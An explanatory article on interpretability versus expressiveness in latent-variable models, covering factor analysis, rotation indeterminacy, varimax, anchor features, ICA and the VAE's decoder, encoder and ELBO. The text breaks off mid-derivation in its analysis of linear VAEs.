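# Interpretability and expressiveness in latent-variable models, from linear factor analysis to variational autoencoders

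## What are latent-variable models, and what is traded for what?

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains many measurements by a few unmeasured quantities. The textbook case is a table of test scores, with one row per person and one column per test. The columns correlate. People who do well on a vocabulary test, for example, tend to do well on a reading test too. A latent-variable model might account for this by supposing that each person has a level of verbal ability and a level of spatial ability, and that every score depends on those two levels plus chance. The abilities are the latent variables, or latents (older work calls them factors). Each observed measurement is a feature.

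The idea also applies outside psychology. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of a cell, where the features are the expression levels of its genes and the latents are biological processes that each affect a group of genes. In a photograph, the features are pixels, and the latents might be content and style.

Latent-variable models are appealing partly because they compress data. A thousand people taking nine tests produce 9,000 scores. A model with two latents summarizes these with 2,000 numbers, two per person, and 18 more that describe how strongly each latent affects each test. If the model is right, the variation it leaves out is mostly noise.

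The modeller still has to choose the function that links latents to features. Factor analysis, the older method, makes each feature a weighted sum of the latents, and a person can read the weights off a table. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses a neural network instead, which can represent far more complicated data, but a person can learn very little from reading its weights.

### The linear model

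Write z for the latents of one person and x for that person's features. The model describes how the data could have arisen, in two steps: draw z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, then draw x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. Since nobody sees z, the probability of a set of scores is an average over every z that could have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Factor analysis fills in this template with the simplest parts available. With each feature measured from its average, it is

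x = Bz + e, with z ~ N(0, I) and e ~ N(0, Σ)

Here z ~ N(0, I) means that the latents are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix B has one row per feature and one column per latent, and each entry is a loading, the fixed number that multiplies a latent to give its contribution to a feature. The noise e has a diagonal covariance matrix Σ, so the noise in one feature is uncorrelated with the noise in any other. Every correlation between features must therefore come through the latents.

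Some invented loadings show how the model behaves, for scores scaled to have variance 1:

| Test | Verbal ability | Spatial ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Maze | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Puzzle | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Raising a person's verbal ability by one unit raises their expected vocabulary score by 0.8, whatever their spatial ability. The table also determines the correlation between any two tests, which is the sum over the latents of the products of their loadings. This is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58 for vocabulary and reading, but only 0.15 for vocabulary and maze. In matrix form, the covariance of the features is BBᵀ + Σ, and p(x) is a Gaussian with that covariance, so a computer can evaluate it without integrating over the latents.

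Factor analysis came out of the study of intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman ranked schoolchildren by their examination results, their teachers' impressions and their schoolmates' opinions of their common sense, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. He concluded that one general ability contributed to every kind of intellectual performance. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone extended the method to any number of factors. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, reported that two factors accounted for most of the variance in nine mental tests, with five verbal tests in one cluster and four performance tests, such as mazes and picture completion, in another. In the same address, he reported that five factors were enough to account for the correlations among sixty adjectives, based on which ones 1,300 people picked to describe someone they knew.

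Thurstone assumed that the contributions of the factors add up in each person's score. His reason was that without this assumption, "the solution seems well-nigh hopeless".

### From a weighted sum to a neural network

Eighty years later it was no longer hopeless. Keep the prior and the noise as they are and replace the weighted sum Bz by a function f:

x = f(z) + e

This f is the decoder, which maps latents to the expected values of the features. In a VAE, it is a neural network. Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018) write the VAE in this form in *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, with the same diagonal noise as a traditional factor model. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced and named the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) independently developed a closely related method and published it weeks later in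 *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*.

Factor analysis is what remains when f is linear, as Rezende and colleagues pointed out at the time. The decoder that Kingma and Welling used for continuous data makes this easy to see. It computes the expected features as

f(z) = W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that the network applies to each number separately. Delete the tanh and the expression collapses to (W₂W₁)z plus a constant. That is a loading matrix B = W₂W₁ and nothing more. (Their version also let the size of the noise vary with z, which has to go as well.) So everything that separates a VAE's account of the data from that of factor analysis sits in the curved part of the decoder.

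For example, one latent z might generate two features, z and z², each with a little noise added. The data lie along a U, but the correlation between the features is exactly zero because z and −z are equally likely and have the same square. Gaussian factor analysis uses only the features' averages, variances and correlations, so there is nothing for a shared latent to explain. Adding latents would not help, since a sum of independent Gaussian variables is always Gaussian and no Gaussian is shaped like a U. A network can fit the U with a single latent because its map from latent to features can be curved.

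Latent-variable models can combine simple distributions into a complicated one. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe p(x) as a kind of infinite mixture in which each value of z contributes one simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the mixture as a whole can contain almost arbitrary dependencies among the features.

### Why a VAE needs an encoder

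With the curve, the integral for p(x) no longer has a formula. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) traces this to the nonlinearity, which also removes the formula for the posterior p(z|x), the distribution over latents given one person's scores. The two problems are the same because p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). Anyone who can compute p(x) can also compute the posterior.

A brute-force grid with ten points along each of twenty latents would need 10²⁰ runs of the decoder for every person in the table. Drawing z at random from the prior is also inefficient, because almost none of the draws could plausibly have produced that person's scores. Better sampling methods need a separate loop for each observation, and Kingma and Welling found that their sampling estimate of the likelihood was reliable only with fewer than about five latents.

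The solution is to train a second network, the encoder, which takes one person's features and outputs a guess at the posterior, q(z|x). This guess is usually a Gaussian with a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each latent. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for every observation, whereas one encoder serves the whole dataset and handles a new person in a single pass. The prior, the decoder and the noise describe how the data arose, and the encoder is only a tool for fitting the model. The decoder therefore determines how a latent affects a feature.

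With the encoder in hand, the log-likelihood splits exactly into two pieces:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The remaining term therefore never exceeds the log-likelihood, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Training adjusts both networks to raise it. The ELBO understates how well a VAE fits by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. This matters for any comparison of fit with factor analysis, which has no such gap because its likelihood is exact.

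The ELBO itself is a reconstruction term minus a penalty:

ELBO(x) = E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

To compute the reconstruction term, pass a person's scores through the encoder, draw a z from the resulting distribution, pass it through the decoder, and see how probable the real scores are under the result. With Gaussian noise of fixed size this amounts to a squared error, weighted more heavily for features with little noise. It rewards latents that preserve whatever is needed to predict the features. (The random draw would normally block the calculus that trains a network. Both groups got round this by writing the draw as z = μ + σε, with ε a standard Gaussian variable, so that changes in μ and σ have a traceable effect.)

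On its own, reconstruction would favour giving each person a private and very exact position, with no regard for the prior. A z drawn afresh from the prior could then land somewhere the decoder had never had to handle, and produce nonsense. The penalty, the divergence of the encoder's guess from the prior, works against this. For Gaussians it is

½ Σₖ ( μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − log σₖ² )

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every person incurs no penalty but carries no information. A latent that places a person at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3 units of log-likelihood, so it is worth using only if it improves reconstruction by more than that. In experiments on handwritten digits and photographs of a face, Kingma and Welling found that surplus latents did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to this penalty.

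Neither term depends on whether a person could say what any given latent does.

### Two goals and three properties

People fit these models for two different reasons. Some want a good model of the distribution of x, so that they can generate realistic new examples, fill in missing values or flag odd observations. Others want to know what the latents are. A biologist, for example, may have no use for simulated cells but want a list of the genes that respond to one process. Kingma and Welling had both aims in 2013, noting that the parameters themselves may interest someone analysing a natural process. Moran and Aragam argue that research on deep generative models has since concentrated on producing samples, and that researchers can do this with a black box, without understanding the underlying mechanism.

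Models with different latents can give exactly the same p(x), so a model can generate data well without helping us understand it. Because such models make identical predictions, we cannot choose between them using held-out data, however much we have. This problem arises even in factor analysis, where an analyst can rotate the Gaussian factors, and the loadings with them, without changing the fit.

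Three properties matter for the comparison. Interpretability is how far a person can state, from the fitted model, what each latent does to each feature. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word and excludes explanations added afterwards. Expressiveness is the range of data distributions that a model can represent with a given number of latents. A neural-network decoder with one latent can represent the U-shaped data above, but Gaussian factor analysis cannot, however many latents it has. Data efficiency is how well a model does for a given number of observations. It can be scored in two ways, one for each goal, and a model could do well on one score and badly on the other. The first is held-out fit, meaning likelihood or reconstruction error on data not used in training, and the second is how closely the model recovers the true latents.

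### The supposed trade-off

The usual claim is that interpretability and expressiveness conflict. Ainsworth and colleagues, who introduced a VAE meant to ease the conflict, describe a "push and pull between interpretability and expressivity". They say that methods for getting interpretable results have mostly relied on linear models, which are less expressive, even though brain recordings, gene expression and financial data are known to contain complex nonlinear relationships. They also find the latents of a standard VAE hard to interpret because each one can interact with the others to produce the features. Moran and Aragam draw a similar contrast. Statisticians have studied the parameters of classical factor models thoroughly, but these models are often too restrictive for images, text and other unstructured data. Neural networks can model such data, but it is hard to tell what they have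 learned.

How much a model should assume depends partly on the amount of data. Strong assumptions help a model learn from few examples, but they are nearly always wrong to some degree, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. With enough data, the method that assumes less therefore tends to do better. Kingma and Welling make this older argument in their 2019 introduction about a different choice, between models of how the data arose and models that only predict a label.

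Applied to latent-variable models, the argument favours factor analysis for small samples and the VAE for large ones. With nine tests and two latents, factor analysis has 18 loadings to estimate. A decoder with one hidden layer of 500 units, the size Kingma and Welling used for handwritten digits, has 6,009 weights and constants. On this view, an analyst with data on a few hundred people should take the readable table, while one with data on a million can give it up for a much better fit.

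## What makes a linear factor model readable, and can the reading be trusted?

That advice assumes that a person who reads the table learns something true from it. The reading itself is easy. Here are four ability tests, simpler than the earlier example because each depends on only one factor:

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0 |
| Maze | 0 | 0.8 |
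| Puzzle | 0 | 0.7 |

Most analysts would quickly label factor 1 "verbal ability" and factor 2 "spatial ability". As in the earlier table, each effect is a single number that applies to every observation, so an extra unit of factor 1 raises the expected score on a given test by the same amount for the weakest reader in the sample as for the strongest.

Finally, the factors' contributions add up without interacting. Someone at 1 on factor 1 and −2 on factor 2 has expected scores of 0.8, 0.7, −1.6 and −1.4 on the four tests. If the factors interacted, the effect of factor 1 on a test would change with the level of factor 2, and no single entry in the loading matrix could describe it.

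When the scores have variance 1 and the factors are uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from that factor. Factor 1 therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary, and noise accounts for the other 36%. Each row of the table shows what a test measures, and each column shows which tests a factor affects. Researchers use the columns to name the factors.

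### The same fit from a different table

A rotation matrix P turns the axes of a space without stretching anything, so PPᵀ = I, the matrix that leaves everything as it was. Moran and Aragam use this to show why the loadings are not unique. Slip PPᵀ into the model and nothing changes:

Bz = B(PPᵀ)z = (BP)(Pᵀz)

The right-hand side is also a factor model, with loadings BP and latents Pᵀz. The new latents satisfy the same assumptions as the old ones, because a cloud of independent Gaussian variables with equal variances is round and looks the same after a turn. The covariance of the features stays the same too:

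(BP)(BP)ᵀ + Σ = BPPᵀBᵀ + Σ = BBᵀ + Σ

When each feature is measured from its average, the Gaussian likelihood depends on the loadings only through this covariance. Any dataset, however large, therefore has the same likelihood under both sets of loadings.

Now turn the example by 45 degrees. Each new loading is a sum or difference of the old pair, divided by √2:

| Test | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
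|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Maze | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Puzzle | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Both tables give the same BBᵀ:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Maze | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

But the two tables give different theories of the mind. In the new one, factor 1 raises all four scores, so it looks like Spearman's general ability. Factor 2 raises maze and puzzle scores and lowers vocabulary and reading scores, which looks like a greater aptitude for shapes than for words. In the old table, vocabulary and maze are uncorrelated because no factor affects both. In the new table, both factors affect both tests, but their effects on the correlation happen to cancel. Rotating the factors by any other angle would give yet another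 theory.

This is the main objection to the claim that linear models are interpretable as they stand. An analyst can easily read either table, but Gaussian data cannot show which one to read, however large the sample. T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin formalised the problem in 1956, and textbooks have repeated it since. Rohe and Zeng (2020) quote the conventional reaction, "how on Earth can we interpret them?", from a set of lecture notes in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*.

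(Four tests are also too few to determine the noise. The correlation of 0.56 fixes only the product of 0.8 and 0.7, so 0.75 and 0.747 would do as well. A third test for each factor would cure this, but it would do nothing about the rotation.)

### Choosing the table with the most zeros

Thurstone looked for what he called simple structure, a rotation in which most loadings are zero. In 1947 he listed five criteria, which require roughly that every test have at least one zero loading, that every factor have zero loadings on several tests, and that few tests load on both factors in any pair. He was surprised that such a plausible idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He also checked the result by eye, plotting the loadings on one factor against those on another. In a good solution, the points lay in two streaks radiating from the origin, and the analyst could rotate the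 axes to run along them. He warned that if the points filled a circle evenly, the figure would be unconvincing wherever one drew the axes.

Thurstone did his rotations by hand. In 1958 the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed a formula, varimax, that a computer could maximise instead. For D features with loadings bⱼₖ, it is

V = Σₖ [ (1/D) Σⱼ bⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/D) Σⱼ bⱼₖ² )² ]

The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings in column k. It is large when a few loadings are big and the rest are close to zero. V is 0.165 for the verbal and spatial table and 0.003 for the 45-degree version, so varimax returns the verbal and spatial table. Varimax remains the most popular rotation and is now used well beyond psychology. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applies it to tests of language models, on the grounds that each question should probe only a few capabilities.

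A modeller can also favour zeros while fitting the model. One way is to subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the loadings' absolute values. That sum is 3.0 in the verbal and spatial table and 4.2 after the 45-degree turn, so the penalty favours the first table, although both fit the data equally well. Bayesian versions use a prior on the loadings, which is a distribution the modeller chooses before seeing the data. The spike-and-slab LASSO of Ročková and George, described in *A Review of Bayesian Methods for Infinite Factorisations* (2023), draws each loading either from a narrow distribution around zero or from a wider one. This prior gives more weight to rotations with many zeros.

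Unlike a rotation, a penalty can reduce fit. Standard penalties also shrink the large loadings the analyst wants to keep. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between sparse loadings and the share of variance the factors explain, and proposes scoring a solution by the geometric mean of explained variance and sparseness. With the paper's recommended settings, the verbal and spatial table scores about 0.56 and the 45-degree table about 0.09, although both explain 56.5% of the variance.

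That is a fair measure of how easy the two tables are to read, but not of which is true. Suppose people differed in general ability and in a bent for shapes over words, as in the 45-degree table. Varimax and the penalty would both still return verbal and spatial ability. When the factors are Gaussian, the preference for zeros comes entirely from the analyst, and collecting more data does not test it.

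### Assuming where the zeros are

The alternative is to assume a pattern in the loadings that a rotation would break. An old and still common choice is to make the loading matrix triangular, with positive numbers on the diagonal. The first feature then loads only on the first factor, the second feature only on the first two, and so on. Only the trivial rotation preserves this pattern. *The generalized lower triangular process prior* (2026) calls this the most widely accepted approach.

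The rule works, but it makes the meaning of the factors depend on the order of the columns in the data. Moran and Aragam object that it ties the first factor to the first feature, which may have no special status. In the four-test example, listing vocabulary and maze first recovers the verbal and spatial table. If vocabulary and reading come first, no rotation satisfies the rule, because a rotation that removes vocabulary's second loading also removes reading's. *Order-invariant prior specification in Bayesian factor analysis* (2014) shows that the usual Bayesian version also depends on the order, and offers a correction. Newer versions use the data to choose which features play the special role. Even so, many such rules have little to do with the subject matter. Bing, He and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, quote an older description of them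 as "more or less arbitrary ways of determining the factor loadings uniquely".

A psychologist with a theory can do better with confirmatory factor analysis, which involves specifying in advance which tests should not load on which factors and fixing those loadings at zero. Only some patterns of zeros determine the remaining loadings up to the sign of each column, and it can be hard to tell which ones do. In *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025) give a condition on the pattern that guarantees this uniqueness. A computer can check the condition efficiently if it limits the size of the sets it searches.

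What if nobody knows where the zeros are? An anchor feature, one that depends on a single factor, can help even if the analyst doesn't know in advance which features are anchors. Bing, Bunea and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Estimation in Structured Factor Models with Applications to Overlapping Clustering*, prove that two anchors per factor are enough to make the loadings unique up to order and sign. They assume that:

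- each anchor has a loading of exactly 1 or −1
- the absolute loadings of every feature sum to at most 1
- the variance of each factor is larger than its covariance with any other factor

The proof shows how to find the anchors. In absolute value, the covariance between two anchors of the same factor equals that factor's variance. An anchor's covariance with any other feature is smaller, because noise or other factors at least partly dilute that feature. The largest absolute covariances in an anchor's row therefore identify the other anchors of its factor. One anchor would not be enough, because its own variance includes noise, while its covariance with a second anchor does not.

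This result allows the factors to be correlated, which is more realistic for abilities but makes the problem harder. Correlated factors can be stretched and sheared as well as rotated, so a model with five factors has 20 numbers to determine instead of 10. On gene-expression data, the method tended to group genes that biologists had already assigned to the same process or function.

The requirement of equal anchor loadings is stronger than it looks, since vocabulary and reading, at 0.8 and 0.7, meet it only after the tests are rescaled. Data can provide evidence against the anchor assumption, because most loading matrices do not contain the required pairs of rows. But data cannot confirm it, because the 45-degree table has no anchors and gives the same covariance as a table made up only of anchors. Still, a biologist can assess the claim that "at least two of these genes respond to this process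 alone", which is not true of a triangular constraint on the loadings. Moran and Aragam suggest that anchors may also explain why sparse priors so often give sensible groups of features, since a matrix with many zeros is more likely to contain anchors.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a data table by the product of a table of loadings and a table of latent values, with no negative numbers in either. This suits word counts or pixel brightness, where a latent can add to a value but not subtract from it. NMF excludes the 45-degree table because it has negative loadings.

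Requiring nonnegative numbers doesn't by itself make a factorisation unique. If every loading and every latent value is strictly positive, one can mix the latents slightly, compensate in the loadings, and still have only positive numbers. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) gives a matrix with two different factorisations, one of which is the matrix times the identity. Uniqueness depends on zeros here too. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) reviews the known conditions. Some require anchors on one side of the product and a certain pattern of zeros on the other. A more relaxed condition requires both sides to be "sufficiently scattered", which roughly means that their rows spread far enough towards the edges of the positive region. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), it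 is unlikely that both sides meet this condition in practice, for instance in imaging or film recommendation. Analysts therefore often add a sparsity penalty to NMF as well.

### Factors that are not Gaussian

The rotation problem arises when the distribution of the latents looks the same from every angle. In his 1860 work on the theory of gases, James Clerk Maxwell showed that among independent variables, only Gaussian ones have this symmetry. If two latents are instead each zero for most people and large for a few, plotting them against each other gives a cross along the axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the cross into an X, so the rotated latents can be told apart from the originals.

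Rohe and Zeng used this to defend varimax after six decades of criticism in textbooks. Their method first runs principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. It then applies varimax to each observation's scores on those components as well as to the loadings. They assume that the factors are independent and that each has a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian, and a higher value usually means heavier tails. Under these assumptions and some limits on the noise, they prove that the estimated factors of every observation converge to the true ones, up to order and sign, as the numbers of observations and features grow together.

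They also show that any factor that is exactly zero for more than five-sixths of observations has a kurtosis above 3. Thurstone's streaks were therefore a sign that the rotation could be recovered, although he had no theory of why. The principal components of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, each recorded by which of 102,660 words it contained, showed clear streaks, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

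I would be wary of carrying this over to ability tests.

Psychologists usually model abilities as Gaussian, and tests of different abilities nearly always correlate, so a theorem that assumes independent, heavy-tailed factors fits abilities poorly. Varimax can also fail on factors that are far from Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng point out that a factor that is either present or absent has too low a kurtosis for Varimax if it is present in about 21% to 79% of observations.

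The proof concerns the rotation with the highest possible varimax score, but Bing, He and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has been proven to find it. They propose finding one factor at a time, and prove that this recovers the loadings, except for their order and sign. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines how success depends on the number of observations, the number of factors and how far the kurtosis is from 3.

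Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the same idea but does not require heavy tails. Its classic use is to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. The basic version is x = Bz, where the latents z are independent and there is no noise. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states the classical result that B is unique, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one latent is Gaussian.

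*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives a short proof for smooth densities. Suppose that two sets of independent latents, z and y, explain the same data. Once each latent has variance 1, y must be a rotation of z, so y = Az. Now take the logarithm of the joint density and differentiate it twice. Independence turns the log-density into a sum with one term per latent, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, for z and for y alike:

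D_y = A D_z Aᵀ

For standard Gaussians, every diagonal entry is −1, and the equation holds for any rotation A. For other densities, the second derivative varies, so we can pick a point where the diagonal entries all differ. The equation then holds only if A does no more than reorder the latents and flip their signs.

So a linear model can have unique latents without a single zero in its loadings, provided that the latents really are independent.

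### Does a unique factor mean anything?

Even if the verbal and spatial table is correct, an analyst can't use it to determine exactly how much verbal ability a given person has. The best estimate from the vocabulary and reading scores correlates 0.86 with the ability itself, and the rest of the ability is unrelated to any of the scores. Flipping the sign of that remainder for everyone gives another set of verbal abilities that satisfies the model equally well but correlates only 0.47 with the first.

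Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this problem to a review of Spearman's 1927 book. Some statisticians regard it as ordinary uncertainty about a person's score, while others think it shows that the factor is not well defined. On either view, adding features reduces the problem, and with twenty verbal tests of the same quality, the 0.47 rises to 0.93. Peeters concludes that factor models suit data with very many features and may not suit traditional behavioural surveys.

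A separate problem is that people can find plausible names for factors even when the data are meaningless. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) ran a standard analysis on random numbers, which they treated as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. Nine factors accounted for 71% of the variance and were easy to name. They called one "Social Leadership" because it had high loadings on warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious. Of the 46 published studies they surveyed, 30 reported no measure of reliability that might have revealed this kind of error.

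Splitting the sample in half and comparing the two sets of loadings would have exposed the random numbers, but this check won't catch everything. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* reports that a factor model fitted a meaningless survey scale almost perfectly. Further analysis suggested that respondents fell into three groups with different habits of answering, such as choosing the midpoint or disagreeing with everything.

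The longest-running dispute is over Spearman's general factor, g. With only one factor there is nothing to rotate, so the loadings are unique up to sign. Yet *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) reports that a century of research has produced no consensus on where g comes from. Candidates include mental power, brain size, working memory and processing speed, but g might not be a cause at all. A factor computed from several poor thermometers corresponds to temperature, which causes the readings, whereas an economic index only summarises how companies are doing and does not make them profitable.

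Mutualism is the proposal that abilities help one another grow, as language helps reasoning and reasoning helps language. In this model, each ability has its own limit, unrelated to the limits of the others, so no single source makes some people better at everything. The scores still end up positively correlated. If every interaction is equally strong, the covariance matrix is exactly that of a one-factor model with equal loadings. Critics have argued that the general factor, g, is stable from about age three, though under mutualism one would expect weaker correlations at that age. Defenders of mutualism dispute the premise.

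The equivalence is a serious problem for anyone reading a loading as a cause, whichever side is right about intelligence. If g is like temperature, raising it would raise every score by the amount in the table. Under mutualism there is no g to raise, and the same loadings only describe how scores vary together across people. VanderWeele and Batty (2023), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, find a similar ambiguity in the number of factors. If one of two distinct factors affects the other over time, the data can look as though there were only one, and researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from a single round of measurement.

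## Why is a neural-network decoder harder to read?

Factor analysis gives a loading for every pair of feature and latent, however that loading is interpreted. A neural-network decoder's weights link latents to hidden units and hidden units to features, so no single weight is the effect of a latent on a feature.

In a neural-network decoder, the nearest counterpart to a loading is the partial derivative ∂fⱼ/∂zₖ, the rate at which feature j changes as latent k alone increases. The Jacobian matrix J(z) contains these derivatives, with one row per feature and one column per latent. In factor analysis, J(z) equals the loading matrix B at every z, whereas in a network it changes with z.

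Suppose that two latents generate a feature by multiplication:

x = z₁z₂ + e

The effect of z₁ on x is then z₂. An extra unit of z₁ raises the expected x by two units for someone with z₂ = 2, lowers it by one for someone with z₂ = −1, and leaves it unchanged for someone with z₂ = 0. So whether z₁ raises or lowers x depends on z₂. The average effect is zero because z₂ has mean zero under the prior, and the correlation between z₁ and x is also zero. A table of average effects would make both latents look irrelevant, although together they determine the expected x exactly.

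A curved function can be easy to read if it has a short formula, as z₁z₂ does, but a trained network doesn't come with one. If a decoder has ten latents and produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, its Jacobian has 40,960 entries, and their values change with z.

### Moving one latent at a time

The usual way to inspect such a decoder is a latent traversal. The analyst encodes one observation, varies one latent from, say, −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and looks at the decoder's output at each step. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) reproduces an example from a β-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, in which changing one latent turns the head from side to side. A β-VAE multiplies the penalty in the ELBO by a constant β, usually greater than 1.

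A traversal is easy to make and often striking, but it follows a single line through the latent space. In the multiplication example, x rises, falls or stays flat along a traversal of z₁, depending on which person the analyst starts from. Checking one latent out of ten against five settings of each of the other nine would take 5⁹ traversals, or about two million, and published figures show only a handful.

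The decoder may also produce things that never occur. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, works through a case where the data contain only two states, −a and a, in equal numbers. The encoder places them in two Gaussian clouds, centred at −m and m with standard deviation s. Where the clouds overlap, the decoder cannot tell which state it should produce, and the output that minimises squared error is a weighted average of the two:

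f(z) = a tanh(mz/s²)

A traversal from one cloud to the other therefore shows a smooth transition through intermediate states that are absent from the data. Someone studying microscope images might take this transition for a physical process. They would discover the error by checking whether the encoder places any real observations along the traversal's path.

### Twisting the latents

Even a traversal that stays close to the data might not reveal anything about how the data arose, because other decoders with different traversals fit equally well. Factor analysis has the same problem, since rotating the factors leaves the fit unchanged, but the problem is much worse for a flexible decoder.

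Take two latents with the usual Gaussian prior. Rotate each point z about the origin, but let the angle θ depend on the point's distance from the origin:

w = R(θ(|z|)) z

Here R(θ) is the matrix that rotates by θ. The result is a twist in which every point stays on its circle around the origin and each circle turns rigidly. The Gaussian prior spreads points evenly around every circle, and turning a circle keeps them evenly spread, so w has exactly the same N(0, I) distribution as z.

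Now give the model a new decoder that undoes the twist before doing what the old one did:

g(w) = f( R(−θ(|w|)) w )

If we draw w from the prior, g(w) has the same distribution as f(z). With the same noise added, both decoders give the same p(x), so we can't distinguish them with any amount of data.

To see what this does to a reading, let f be the linear decoder in which vocabulary loads 0.8 on verbal ability alone and maze loads 0.8 on spatial ability alone. Let the angle be 90 degrees times the distance from the origin. A traversal of w₁, with w₂ held at zero, looks like this:

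| w₁ | Verbal ability | Spatial ability | Expected vocabulary | Expected maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |

Nobody could give w₁ a sensible name, but a model that uses it fits as well as the true one. Because g is nonlinear, factor analysis cannot represent it and is limited to rigid rotations. A neural network can represent g because it can model nonlinear relationships, which also lets it fit U-shaped data. Since θ can be almost any function of distance, infinitely many decoders fit as well as the true one.

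Non-Gaussian latents solve the rotation problem in a linear model, but not in a model with a neural-network decoder. For example, two independent latents might be uniform between 0 and 1, with a person at 0.9 and 0.5. Converting each value to the Gaussian value with the same percentile gives 1.28 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to percentiles of 0.82 and 0.82. The new latents are still independent and uniform, but each is a mixture of the old two. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls this the "rotated-Gaussian" construction, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) traces it to Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen.

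Hyvärinen and Pajunen gave the general result in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999). If the function that mixes the latents is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, and the paper shows how to build families of them. A second construction, which *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) attributes to Darmois, is even more damaging because it lets any chosen feature qualify as an independent latent. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case". For example, given two test scores, x₁ and x₂, we can replace x₂ with a person's percentile on the second test among people with the same x₁. This percentile is uniform whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁, and the two together are enough to recover both scores. The first test score therefore qualifies as an independent latent, and the second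 would qualify if we started from x₂ instead.

Locatello and colleagues later proved a similar theorem about disentanglement, and many of the remedies rely on side information such as labels. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen also found a remedy that needs no extra data. They showed that with two latents, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the decoder preserves angles and some further assumptions hold. Our twist shears the plane as it turns, so it does not preserve angles.

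### How a restricted encoder picks out axes

These arguments concern the likelihood, whereas VAE training maximises the ELBO. Two decoders with the same likelihood can have different ELBOs, because the encoder may match one decoder's posterior better than the other's. Training will then favour the decoder whose posterior is matched better.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analyse the simplest case, a VAE whose decoder and encoder are both linear:

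x | z ~ N(Wz + m, σ²I) and q(z|x) = N(V(x − m), D)

W holds the loadings, m is the mean of the features, V is the encoder's matrix, and D is the encoder's covariance. As in nearly all VAEs, D is diagonal, so the encoder treats its errors about different latents as uncorrelated. The decoder half of this model is probabilistic principal component analysis (probabilistic PCA), which is factor analysis with the same noise variance in every feature. Its true posterior is also Gaussian, with covariance

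σ²(WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹

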